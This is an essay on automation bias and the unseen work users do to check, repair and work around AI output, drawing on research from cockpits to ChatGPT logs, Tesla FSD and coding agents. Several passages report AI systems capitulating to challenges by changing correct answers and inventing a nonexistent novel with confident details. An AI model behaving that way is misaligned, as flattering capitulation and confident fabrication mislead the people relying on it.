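# Automation bias and the work of checking AI output

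## What are automation bias and verification labour?

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits, and it now also occurs among people who use AI systems to write or to diagnose. Verification labour is the time, attention and expertise that someone puts into checking whether output is correct and fit for use.

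A transport officer at a city council asks an AI system for a six-page report on local buses, for a committee that meets the next morning. The text arrives in under a minute and reads well. It contains perhaps forty checkable statements, all but one of them correct. The error is on page four, where last year's fall in passenger numbers is given as 12%, while the figure in the bus company's own return to the council is 2%.

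### One wrong figure

If the officer copies the 12% into her recommendation and proposes to cut a route, she makes a *commission error*, which means acting on wrong output from an automated system. Suppose the software also marks doubtful numbers. If she approves page four because the software marked nothing there, she makes an *omission error*, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

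*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on a series of studies, describes an experiment in which people could make both omission and commission errors. Eighty students worked at a simulated flight display. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid was fallible and the gauges beside it were not. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and on six others it recommended something that the other instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed more of the unannounced events than students without it, which is why omission errors are treated as a product of automation and not just of ordinary inattention. The two errors are harder to separate in a written report, since the 12% is both a wrong statement and a problem that nothing flagged.

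*Complacency* means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Skimming an AI-written canteen menu is not complacent, because little depends on it. The officer, however, may have received forty good reports from the system before this one and started skimming. Complacency concerns how closely she monitors the system, while automation bias concerns which evidence she bases her decision on. The two overlap considerably, and a single lapse often involves both.

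Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define *trust* as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Reliance* is the behaviour of using the output. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, because time and effort also matter. The officer may doubt the 12% figure and still use it because the committee meets at nine.

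Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. As an example of too much trust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. As an example of too little, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Trust can also be more or less specific. An officer who trusts the system's prose but not its numbers is better placed than one who trusts every part of it equally.

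*Over-reliance* is accepting output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring output that is right. After an embarrassing committee meeting, the officer might under-rely on the system by throwing out all its figures, including the correct ones, and compiling her own. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 review of research for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes a way of scoring it from two percentages: how often users accept correct output and how often they reject incorrect output. A perfect score needs 100% on both.

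Such scores depend on someone already knowing the right answer, and on each output being wholly right or wholly wrong. Neither is true of the bus report. Passi and colleagues therefore favour judging reliance by whether following the system was a sensible policy given what one could expect of it, a standard they take from the researchers Fok and Weld. If a person gets a kind of question right 60% of the time and the AI gets it right 99.999% of the time, an unsure person does well to follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Under the definitions above, that occasion still counts as over-reliance. A count of over-reliance therefore shows how many wrong outputs people accepted, and does not by itself prove that anyone was careless.

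### The work of checking

The officer's verification labour starts with deciding what to check. The wrong statement looks like the other thirty-nine. She will probably check the statements that would do the most harm if they were false, or the ones that seem odd to her. She has to know something about buses to find a 12% fall odd.

Next she needs independent evidence, from a source that would not share the system's mistake. The bus company's return will do. Asking the same system again provides much weaker evidence. Passi and colleagues note that language models often apologise and change their answers when a user challenges them, even if the original answer was correct. In their example, a model is asked whether it is sure and changes its answer for the location of the Taj Mahal to Australia.

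Comparing the two numbers also takes judgement. They can differ and both be right if the return covers the financial year and the report the calendar year, or if one leaves out school services. Once she is satisfied that 12% is wrong, she has to correct it, which usually means changing the text that depends on it too. Here she has to remove the paragraph that explains the steep fall and the recommendation based on it.

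She must then decide when to stop checking, and the text has no sign of when she has checked enough. If one of forty statements is false, a random check of ten has a one-in-four chance of including it. To have a 90% chance, she would need to check thirty-six, which is about as much work as writing the report herself.

Researchers can observe parts of this work. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection with AI support, measured how long participants spent on each level of the information, how often they clicked, and how many pages they visited. More time does not always go with more clicks. In one task, participants the researchers had made aware of system errors spent an average of 121 seconds on one level, compared with 234 seconds in the control group, but clicked there more often (33 times compared with 28). Individuals varied widely, and neither measure shows whether a participant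 compared what was on the page with anything.

Verification is part of *repair*, the work users do to make up for a system's shortcomings, often without noticing that they do it. The officer is repairing when she rewords her request twice and drops a paragraph that missed the point. Suppose she commissions a hundred reports a year, ten contain a false figure, and she finds and corrects eight of the errors. Her *catch rate*, the share of the tool's errors that its user detects and corrects, is 80%. The *delivered error rate*, the share of finished work that is still wrong after she has checked it, is 2%.

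### Where the ideas come from

The idea that automation creates work for the person beside it is older than any of these terms. In *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) starts with a designer who sees the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. The designer cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designer may have given little thought to supporting that work. The operator has to monitor the automated system and take over when it fails.

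Operators have to take over from automation when the process is behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual even though they have had less practice than usual. Operators on manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly when the automatic controls fail doesn't have time to do this.

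Bainbridge did not think monitoring was easier. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her deeper objection was that operators are given "an impossible task", because they must check the decisions of a computer that was installed to make those decisions better than they can. They cannot follow the decisions in real time, so they can only judge whether they look acceptable, and if human judgement was not adequate to the problem in the first place, they have no good basis for that either.

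That argument applies most strongly when the checker has only his own inferior judgement to rely on. The transport officer is better placed than Bainbridge's operator to check the 12% figure, because a passenger count has a source that she can open. But if the report also concludes that the whole network needs redesigning, and the system has weighed more data than she could read in a month, her position is much closer to the operator's. Bainbridge also cited an early experiment by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer aid than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer, an early case of verification labour, added to their workload.

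The term "automation bias" came out of a research programme by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and others with NASA's Ames Research Center. It appears in the subtitle of a paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. *Automation Bias*, a later study of pilots in computerised cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses the term for omission and commission errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Later writers mostly use it for the tendency behind the errors. A study that counts only errors would miss some cases of this tendency, such as an officer forwarding an accurate report without reading it.

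The same two errors occur well outside aviation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on clinically incorrect alerts. The case for the software was still strong, because correct alerts dramatically reduced prescribing errors. The paper concludes that clinicians need to verify the software's output to tell when it is right, although the remedies researchers had tried until then had achieved little.

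In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that the field still uses. Use is an operator's choice to turn automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. (In writing on AI policy, "misuse" now usually means malicious use.) Disuse is neglecting or under-using automation. They say false alarms commonly cause it, and designers make false alarms more likely when they ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of the hours without one. The operator will hear about ten false alarms for every real one, and may well start ignoring the alarm.

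Parasuraman and Riley's last term, abuse, applies to designers who automate a function, and managers who install the result, without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. With this term, they assign responsibility for the leftover work that Bainbridge described. They add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse, which makes it hard to treat over-reliance as simply the operator's failing.

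### What generative AI changes

One could list the ways the older systems failed. The aid in Skitka's experiment dealt with three types of event, it could fail by giving no prompt or a bad one, and the correct answer was on the same screen. A system that writes reports has open-ended output, so its possible failures can't be listed in this way. Passi and colleagues add that the same request can produce different output at different times, so the fact that one report passed inspection is weak evidence that the next one will be sound.

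Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the current official summary of the evidence, after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) document failures including legal briefs that cite nonexistent precedents, invented fare reductions for bereaved passengers, and failed calculations. They also write that developers often cannot anticipate specific failure modes or demonstrate that a given failure will not occur. The officer therefore cannot work down a list of known faults, which makes deciding what to check, the first part of her job, the hardest part to do well.

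A person checking AI output can't rely on its style to find errors either, because a language model's false sentences are as grammatical and confident as its true ones. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and worried about controllers that hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. According to Passi and colleagues, users often take the fluency, length and speed of the output as signs that it is accurate. Bengio and colleagues found that systems had generally become more reliable over the year to February 2026, but that even leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates. Greater reliability leaves users with fewer errors to find, but it also brings them closer to the situation in which Bainbridge expected monitoring to fail, where the automatic system has worked acceptably for a long time.

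Bengio and colleagues define automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This is slightly narrower than the definition used here because it excludes the officer who never opens the bus company's return and so has no contradictory information to discount. They report that evidence of the bias in work with generative AI has accumulated, and that the bias appears to vary in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. They discuss the bias among risks to human autonomy and cover faulty output in a separate section on malfunctions.

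A tool that needs checking gives its user extra work, whether or not it is in her job description. Automation bias is one reason the checking doesn't get done, but there are others. The officer may distrust the 12% figure but have no access to the return, or have the return open and not know which year it covers. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. A manager who finds false figures in finished reports therefore cannot tell from the figures alone whether the staff trusted the system too much or had too little time to check it.

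## How do users come to do the work that an imperfect tool leaves undone?

People need no training to repair a tool's output because they already repair each other's talk. A listener works out which door "the door" refers to, or lets a wrong word pass because the meaning was clear. Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk turn by turn, call the moves that fix such problems "repair". Users bring this habit to machines, and it leads to much of the work they do for an imperfect tool.

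### Making sense of random answers

In the late 1950s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel tested how much of a conversation one side can supply. He told students that he was exploring alternatives to psychotherapy, and had them ask a counsellor about a serious personal problem, using only questions that could be answered yes or no. Ten students took part, according to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, each speaking over an intercom to someone behind a screen. After each answer, the student reflected on it with the microphone muted. The counsellor was a fake, and the answers, half of them yes and half no, had been chosen in advance using a table of random numbers.

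ReviseSociology (2024), a teaching site, describes the session of a Jewish student who was worried about how his parents would react to his relationship with a Catholic woman. Some of the answers he got contradicted earlier ones, but he still found the answers helpful and sensible. The other students thought much the same of theirs.

The students first took each yes or no as an answer to the question they had just asked. If the answer made no obvious sense, they asked another question to find out what the counsellor meant, and reinterpreted the earlier answer in light of the later one. Students who got especially bizarre answers decided that the counsellor was antisocial, which let them go on believing that the answers formed a pattern. The experiment involved ten students whom the experimenter had misled, so it can't show how common this is, but it does show that advice can come entirely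 from the person asking for it.

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, often considered the first chatbot, at MIT between 1964 and 1966. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) says he meant it as a platform for studying conversation between people and machines. ELIZA's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, ranked them and picked a reply from a prepared set, so "mother" produced a question about the user's family. If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on".

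Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because patients expect therapists to be evasive. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the remark has a purpose. ELIZA had no purpose in its remarks, so users supplied one themselves. In a recording on the radio programme 99% Invisible, Weizenbaum says he sat his secretary down to try the program, and after two or three exchanges she asked him to leave the room.

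Weizenbaum attributed such reactions to delusional thinking. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs a different explanation from the papers of Garfinkel, who worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968. In his account, people in conversation have obligations to each other, including treating the other party as competent until shown otherwise. ELIZA's users met these obligations. Because the program could not do its share, they did extra work, which left them more invested in the exchange and more satisfied with it. Garfinkel's account better explains why some people who knew ELIZA was a program still wanted to be alone with it, since the habit of treating the other party as competent persists despite that knowledge.

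In the 1980s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied the same habit at a photocopier. She filmed pairs of people at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto as they used a large copier with an unfamiliar computerised help system. The system followed a plan for the job the users had selected. It could register only what the machine's sensors picked up, such as a pressed button or a raised cover, and not the users' talk or puzzled looks. The users took whatever appeared on the display as a response to what they had just done. They assumed a new instruction meant that the last step had worked, even when it hadn't. When the same instruction came back, they had to decide whether the procedure called for repeating the step or the machine had failed to register it the first time.

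In *Artifictional intelligence*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2018) warns against what he calls the Surrender, in which people lose sight of computers' limitations and submit to stupid machines. This can happen unnoticed partly because users repair the machines' mistakes. Collins argues that users mend a computer's failures of understanding in the same way that listeners continually mend each other's broken sentences. But a person who misspeaks usually knows what he meant and can reject a wrong correction. If there was no intended meaning behind a program's output, the user supplies one, and the program will not correct it.

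Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, looked for this kind of user work in conversations with ChatGPT, using the older GPT-3.5 model. They typed that they had dropped a violin on a bottle and it broke. The chatbot assumed that the violin had broken and offered sympathy. When they replied that they had meant the bottle, the chatbot retold the story correctly. When they wrote only that "the other thing" broke and left small pieces of glass, it apologised but wrongly described someone dropping a bottle. The chatbot's replies were better when the user's correction supplied more of the answer.

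A current model may well handle the violin example, and a few dialogues with an old model prove little about what language models can understand. But only the user knows which object is lying in pieces on the floor, however much the model improves.

### Five kinds of work

Outside the laboratory, users adapt the input, choose suitable tasks, interpret the output, correct it and deal with the consequences. The transport officer with the wrong bus figure would do at least three of these.

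Voice assistants are the most familiar case of users adapting their input. People slow down, over-pronounce and cut a request to the few words that the software reliably recognises. Speakers whose accents it recognises poorly have to do this more. *When ChatGPT gets it wrong (2026)* examines a related problem, in which a reply shows that the system has misunderstood and the learner has to explain in a foreign language what they meant. The study covers 30 Korean learners of English at three levels of proficiency, in more than twelve hours of spoken role-play with ChatGPT-4.

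When requests are written, users adapt more deeply, by rearranging their own work. In *Configuration Work*, Alcaras and Ricci (2025) followed eight final-year Master's students at Sciences Po in Paris for seven months, from September 2024, as they worked on internships, research jobs or consulting projects. The students shared more than 600 conversations with language models, wrote about 400 pages of notes and discussed them in 30 hours of meetings. Alcaras and Ricci use "configuration work" to mean the effort of making a general-purpose system usable for one professional task. Alice, a legal intern, found that the model could not handle what she thought of as a single task, so she divided it into steps. Constance, an economist, noticed that extra documents made the answers worse, and began opening a separate chat for each narrow question.

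In a factory, managers or engineers usually decide how to divide up a job before a machine takes over part of it. Here the student had to divide the work alone, often after the first attempt had failed.

On a long project, users also have to keep the system informed. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (Çögenli, 2026) draws on a record of 843 turns in which a founder with no technical training developed a mobile app with an AI assistant. The activities in the record included restoring continuity, clarifying problems and revising specifications. In an analysis developed with the AI model Claude, Çögenli calls the work of keeping such a collaboration usable "continuity labour".

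Users also save effort by choosing which tasks to hand over. Alcaras and Ricci's participants mostly gave the models standard tasks with precise rules, such as formatting references. Some preferred tasks they knew well enough to judge the result quickly. Others handed over work outside their expertise, either because they cared less about it or because they knew too little to apply more than a crude test. Code was popular for that reason, since it either runs or doesn't. This is a sensible way to save effort but a poor way to catch errors, because code can run and still calculate the wrong thing, and users have picked the task partly because they won't be able to tell.

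Users have to interpret both what an answer says and what it reveals about the tool. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates at an American university over one academic year. When an answer ignored something from earlier in the conversation, students tended to conclude that ChatGPT had forgotten it. The likelier cause was a limit on how much text the model can take in at once. Even if their explanation was wrong, it was useful, because supplying the information again or starting a new chat is a reasonable response to either problem.

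In the same logs, students also corrected ChatGPT. Some overrode it on points of form, as a programmer would, and some flatly rejected an answer before restating the question. Others gave orders ("i said its A, so say that"). In one ten-turn exchange about a chemical buffer tank, a student went through the derivation step by step, noticed that it left out the density, and supplied the right equation. Students tended to become more polite after a failure. After ChatGPT gave several wrong answers and apologies in a logic quiz, one student reassured it that there was no issue.

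Ammari and colleagues counted 80 messages containing "wrong", 56 with "rewrite" and six with "are you sure". These counts are small for a corpus of that size, but a phrase search misses students who paste in the right equation without comment, as well as errors that nobody noticed.

People who work alongside the machine also correct it physically. Fox and colleagues (2023) studied waste workers whose workplaces had brought in AI systems, and called the workers' efforts "patchwork". According to Çögenli's summary, these frontline workers calibrated the technology, traced its faults and repaired them, closing the gap between its promised and actual performance.

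Sometimes correcting a tool's error isn't worth the trouble, and the user bears the loss. In Ammari and colleagues' logs, ChatGPT gave a student looking for recent young-adult fiction the title, synopsis and publication date of a novel that does not exist. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT suggested bookshops and libraries. The student asked one unrelated question and left. *Computer says* (Timms, 2018), a review of Collins's book, retells how Collins had to buy another plane ticket because the airline's system treated Harry and Harold Collins as different people.

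The consequences can also affect someone who never typed a request. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (Sohn, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 drivers for Shucle, a South Korean ride-pooling service run by Hyundai. Software decides which passengers share a vehicle, which route it takes and who gets out first. The drivers carry out these decisions in front of the passengers who dislike the results. When a detour appears on the screen, one driver starts watching the passenger in the mirror. Another apologises as if the delay were the driver's own fault. Passengers ask why the route has changed, and drivers, who have little access to the software's reasons, piece together an explanation from experience. Some bend the rules by stopping a little short of the official stop or taking a shortcut, and one admitted to speeding to make up lost time.

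Drivers do this work even when the software works as intended. It makes the whole fleet efficient, which means some passengers wait longer than they would like, and drivers have to manage their dissatisfaction. Sohn and colleagues call this frontstage mediation, after the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between what an audience sees and what goes on behind the scenes. Their evidence is drivers' own accounts, which are a better guide to how much effort drivers put in than to how much it soothed passengers.

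### Why users accept the job

A bad answer may be the fault of the model or of the request, and users often can't tell which from the answer alone. Since they can change only the request, it is natural for them to conclude that they prompted badly, and experience can seem to confirm this. Suppose a system gets a certain task right half the time, however the request is worded. A user who rewords the request after each failure will get a good answer within three attempts seven times out of eight. If the second or third attempt succeeds, the user will probably credit the new wording, although repeating the old wording would have worked just as often.

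Alcaras and Ricci's participants offer limited support for this. Agnès, who had worked at an embassy, blamed one dead end on not knowing enough about the subject to ask better questions. Constance said she lacked the tools to understand the breakdown. But several participants eventually blamed the machine, which they decided was inconsistent. Tobias kept adding to his prompts that the matter was very important for his work. He could not tell whether this improved the answers, but it persuaded him that he had made enough of an effort.

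People may also keep going because of the effort they have already spent. A user who has spent twenty minutes explaining a legal case to a model loses that work if he gives up, and Garfinkel's finding that extra work makes people more satisfied is consistent with this. But the newer studies contain at least as much evidence of people giving up. Camille, another law student, described rephrasing and clarifying until she ran out of time and motivation. The student with the nonexistent novel stopped after a single follow-up. Sunk effort probably matters more when the answer is nearly right and seems to need only one more correction, but these studies did not measure that.

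Employers' expectations matter more in some jobs than in others. Shucle's drivers cannot refuse the work, because the company employs them to carry out the software's decisions, and passengers' ratings count toward their evaluations. Alcaras and Ricci point out that many office workers start using language models on their own initiative, and some hide it because colleagues might think them lazy or incompetent. A worker who hides the tool also has to hide the time she spends making it work. If her manager notices only that drafts arrive sooner and shortens the deadlines, she cannot explain how she spent the rest of the time without revealing the tool.

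People also accept this extra work because they benefit from it. Agnès found that detailed prompts produced fewer invented answers. Ammari and colleagues describe students learning to add constraints to a question, such as the starting value in a physics problem, to narrow the range of possible answers. Some benefits had little to do with the output. Charlotte asked ChatGPT for short scripts before telephone calls in English, her second language. She seldom looked at them, but having one calmed her. After six months, most of Alcaras and Ricci's group said the models had not lived up to their promise, but that they would miss them.

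### Ordinary skill, or someone else's cost?

Every tool takes some effort to use. Drivers learn to find the biting point of a clutch, and office workers learned to type search terms instead of questions. People generally call this skill, or innovation when a user finds a use or method the designers hadn't thought of. It is fair to ask why the same effort should count as a burden when the tool is a language model.

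*Making AI Work* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that fits the objection well. A university employee wanted colleagues without technical training to be able to ask Microsoft Copilot about a staff development fund. The fund's transaction log, which would exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, was too long for Copilot to process, so the employee wrote a short program that joined the data and summarised it in files Copilot could handle. The paper treats this as completing a system that its makers had left unfinished. The employee chose the project, and it solved a real problem. Software that can write and run its own code could now do much of this step, so some of this work may also be temporary.

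But the programming was the smaller part of the job. A senior leader imposed zero-cost conditions and a central approval process, a manager publicly questioned the employee's job title, and the finished workaround ran outside the university's official systems. This account comes from one party to the dispute, and the manager might describe it differently. The account still makes the objection harder to apply, because the work was innovation and the university had arranged to pay nothing for it.

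Calling the work a skill also implies that people get better at it with practice. The two student studies seem to disagree about this. Ammari and colleagues describe a "repair literacy" that students build by diagnosing and recovering from failures. Alcaras and Ricci found that unpredictability kept their participants from turning experience into expertise. Agnès said that the more precisely she tried to word a request, the more random the results became. Several others stopped trying to write better prompts.

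The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Students in both studies learned general tactics, such as asking for less at once, adding a constraint or starting a new chat. Alcaras and Ricci's participants could not learn which wording would produce which result, so they lacked the kind of control a driver gets over a clutch. Ammari and colleagues' logs can't settle whether students got better at repair, because counts of what students typed over a year don't show whether their corrections worked more often by the end. Newer models have also replaced the ones used in both studies. More predictable models would strengthen the case that users develop skill, although a user who has learned one model's quirks may have to start again with the next.

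The objection holds when users gain lasting control through practice, benefit from their own effort, and could have refused to make it. Constance's separate chats meet these conditions fairly well. She chose the tool, the answers improved, and she could have gone back to writing her own code, even if relying on the tool made her feel less accomplished.

Collins's second airline ticket doesn't meet this condition, because he gained no skill by buying it and the airline's rule about names cost the airline nothing. Somebody wrote that rule, but Collins had nobody to argue with. Timms concludes that computers are dangerous less because they are stupid than because they let people in large organisations rule others anonymously.

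The ride-pooling drivers are a harder case. They took a job that involves passengers, and drivers apologised for delays long before software was involved. They are also paid, and may well become good at calming people down. But they did not agree to answer for decisions that they can neither change nor properly explain, under a rating system in which a passenger's annoyance with the route can count against them. Their formal role doesn't mention this work. A driver who speeds to make up a delay in turn shifts some of the burden to other people on the road, who did not agree to take it on.

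Supermarket self-checkout also shifts work between people. Customers do a job that cashiers used to do, and cashiers have to deal with the customers who get annoyed. Sohn and colleagues cite research in which cashiers responded by blaming the machine or giving customers extra service. Customers who want to leave quickly may be happy to do the extra work, but those who struggle with the screen have no choice if the shop has closed its staffed tills.

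Whether a burden has been passed on to users can depend on what their employer does later. If the transport officer learns to get usable bus reports out of an AI system and keeps the afternoon she saves, she has gained a skill. But that skill becomes unpaid work if the council doubles the number of reports it expects and makes no allowance for the rewording and checking. The council may not know it has done this. Successful repair leaves almost no record. Shucle's logs can record that a driver left the route, but not why, and a passenger who never got angry does not appear in them. Sohn and colleagues nevertheless warn against turning the work into another metric, since drivers would then be held accountable for that too.

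## Why can users' work make a tool look more capable than it is?

Because users' repairs are so hard to see, anyone who judges a tool by the finished work will credit the tool with some of the user's effort, as Collins feared. A simple model gives a rough idea of how large this error can be.

### Errors made and errors delivered

If a tool gets a share *e* of its tasks wrong and its user has a catch rate of *d*, the delivered error rate is

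*e*(1 − *d*).

If a tool gets 20 out of 100 reports wrong and the user fixes 90% of those, only two wrong reports reach the committee, which sees an error rate of 2% instead of 20%. If the user gets busier and catches only half, ten wrong reports reach the committee, and the tool looks five times worse even though it hasn't changed.

The committee can't work out the tool's error rate from the finished reports either. If 2% of those reports are wrong, the tool might err 2% of the time while its user checks nothing, or it might err 40% of the time while its user catches 95% of the errors. If a manager sees the 2% and ends the checking as a waste of time, the share of wrong reports could stay at 2% or rise to 40%.

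The formula assumes that each piece of work is wholly right or wholly wrong, that corrections work, and that the user never makes a right answer wrong. Its least realistic assumption is probably that every error is equally easy to catch. Suppose ten of the twenty wrong reports contain glaring errors and ten contain subtle ones, and the user catches all the glaring errors and eight of the subtle ones. Her catch rate is 90%. If the next version of the tool makes no glaring errors, its error rate halves to 10%, but her catch rate falls to 80% even though she checks just as carefully, so two wrong reports in a hundred still reach the committee.

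### Discarded drafts and avoided tasks

Users also make a tool look more capable by throwing away its failures. If a tool succeeds on half its attempts and a user asks for four drafts, she has a 94% chance of getting at least one good one. A colleague who sees only the draft she kept may think the tool usually writes that well.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A tool that always succeeds on half of all tasks and never on the other half would also succeed on 50% of single attempts, but asking it four times would not help. Real tools probably fall in between, because a model that lacks a fact will tend to lack it in every draft.

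The user also has to recognise a good draft. If she picks one at random, her success rate is back to 50%. Suppose instead that she reads the drafts in order and takes the first one that looks right, accepting 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones. Each draft she reads then has a 45% chance of being good and accepted, a 15% chance of being bad and accepted, and a 40% chance of being rejected. Over four drafts, she ends up with a good one about 73% of the time and a bad one about 24% of the time. The improvement from 50% to 73% depends on both her judgement and the extra drafts.

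Experienced users also learn what not to ask for. Suppose the transport officer's AI system gets 5% of summaries and 50% of statistical comparisons wrong. Suppose also that these rates stay the same and that she can tell the two kinds of task apart before she asks. In her first month, she asks for equal numbers of each, and the system errs on 27.5% of her requests. A year later, nine in ten of her requests are for summaries, and it errs on 9.5%. She may sincerely tell colleagues that the system has got much better. The students in Paris probably improved their models' apparent record in the same way.

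### Cars with a driver watching

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car while a person watches the road and takes over when necessary. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the company's figures for twelve months in North America. Cars using FSD had 1,579 major collisions (ones that set off an airbag or another restraint) over 9.48 billion miles, or one every 6.0 million miles. Teslas driven by hand, with safety features such as automatic emergency braking, had one every 2.0 million miles. Tesla estimates the American average at one every 0.66 million miles.

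These figures don't show how many crashes drivers prevented. In the model's terms, they give *e*(1 − *d*) but not *d*. If drivers prevent two out of three crashes the software would otherwise have, the software alone would crash about as often as a hand-driven Tesla. If they prevent nine out of ten, it would crash slightly more often than Tesla's estimate for the average American driver. If they prevent hardly any, the low crash rate is due almost entirely to the software.

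Tesla's crash count is strict in one respect, because it attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had already taken over and regardless of who was at fault. The count therefore includes crashes that drivers tried but failed to prevent by taking over, and crashes they caused by taking over needlessly. But when a driver prevents a crash by taking over, the trip adds to FSD's safe miles.

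Drivers also choose where to switch FSD on. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that FSD is becoming less safe because crashes have risen faster than miles. It also notes that non-highway driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. City driving is harder, so part of the decline in safety could come from drivers trusting FSD on harder roads, just as part of its earlier record may have come from drivers using it mainly on easy ones.

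The evidence for the driver and software together is more favourable. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer* covers Tesla's first year of FSD data from Australia and New Zealand. Cars using FSD had one collision per 1.78 million kilometres, while Teslas driven by hand had one per 1.07 million. The rate was 40% lower with FSD, though the two groups may have differed in their roads and drivers. Zurich Australia, an insurer, now offers cheaper premiums to drivers who use FSD. This makes sense for an insurer, which covers the driver and the software together, but it is weak evidence about how the software would do by itself.

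Some complaints about Tesla's statistics are unrelated to drivers' work. According to AutoWeek's *Tesla heeft misleidende informatie aan RDW gegeven*, researchers told Reuters that the safety figures Tesla gave the Dutch vehicle authority were very misleading. One objection was that Tesla counted only FSD crashes that set off airbags but compared them with national figures that included milder crashes. Tesla did not comment to AutoWeek.

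### Agents with a researcher watching

Software companies can record users' interventions more easily than carmakers can count the crashes that drivers prevented. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, which write and run programs with some independence. It groups tasks by how long they would take a person. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group "involved 1 or more interventions".

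An intervention may not have been necessary for the task to succeed. A researcher may have stepped in to correct a mistake or because she had changed her mind about what she wanted. But OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering to succeed, especially on complex tasks.

Suppose agents succeeded on 60 out of 100 such tasks, and someone intervened in 33 of the successes. Without those interventions, the agents would have succeeded on at least 27 tasks and perhaps on all 60. They might have succeeded on more than 60 if some interventions disrupted work that was going well. OpenAI could narrow the range by running the tasks again without interventions.

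The success rate also depends on OpenAI's method, which used another AI agent to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If the excluded tasks were mostly failures that were hard to spot, the published rates are too high. Researchers may also have learned which four-hour tasks to hand over. But they gave agents more high-level and long-running work as the year went on, which would tend to lower the success rate.

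OpenAI also announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The interventions are compatible with that claim because the definition includes human direction, but they would count against a claim that the agent could do the same work without human help.

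### Who found the enzyme?

People's work is harder to separate from the software's when they do it before the software starts. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the company's AI model, Claude, with a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a pattern of repeats, first noticed in bacterial DNA, that became the basis of a gene-editing tool.

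Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that in 21 hours, about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents narrowed about 3,500 candidates to 20 and wrote reports on those for scientists to examine. One agent noticed evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. Biologists already knew about the enzyme, so Anthropic's claim concerns the repeats and a partner gene. When Anthropic published the work, nobody had peer-reviewed it, and the company did not know what the system did.

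Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had already been studying the same system for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the system. His group had also shared unpublished results from the same experimental data that Anthropic's agents later retrieved. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material.

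Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Its technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, supports part of the claim to autonomy. In it, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues use records of the agents' sessions to argue that Claude found the repeats by examining the DNA sequences directly.

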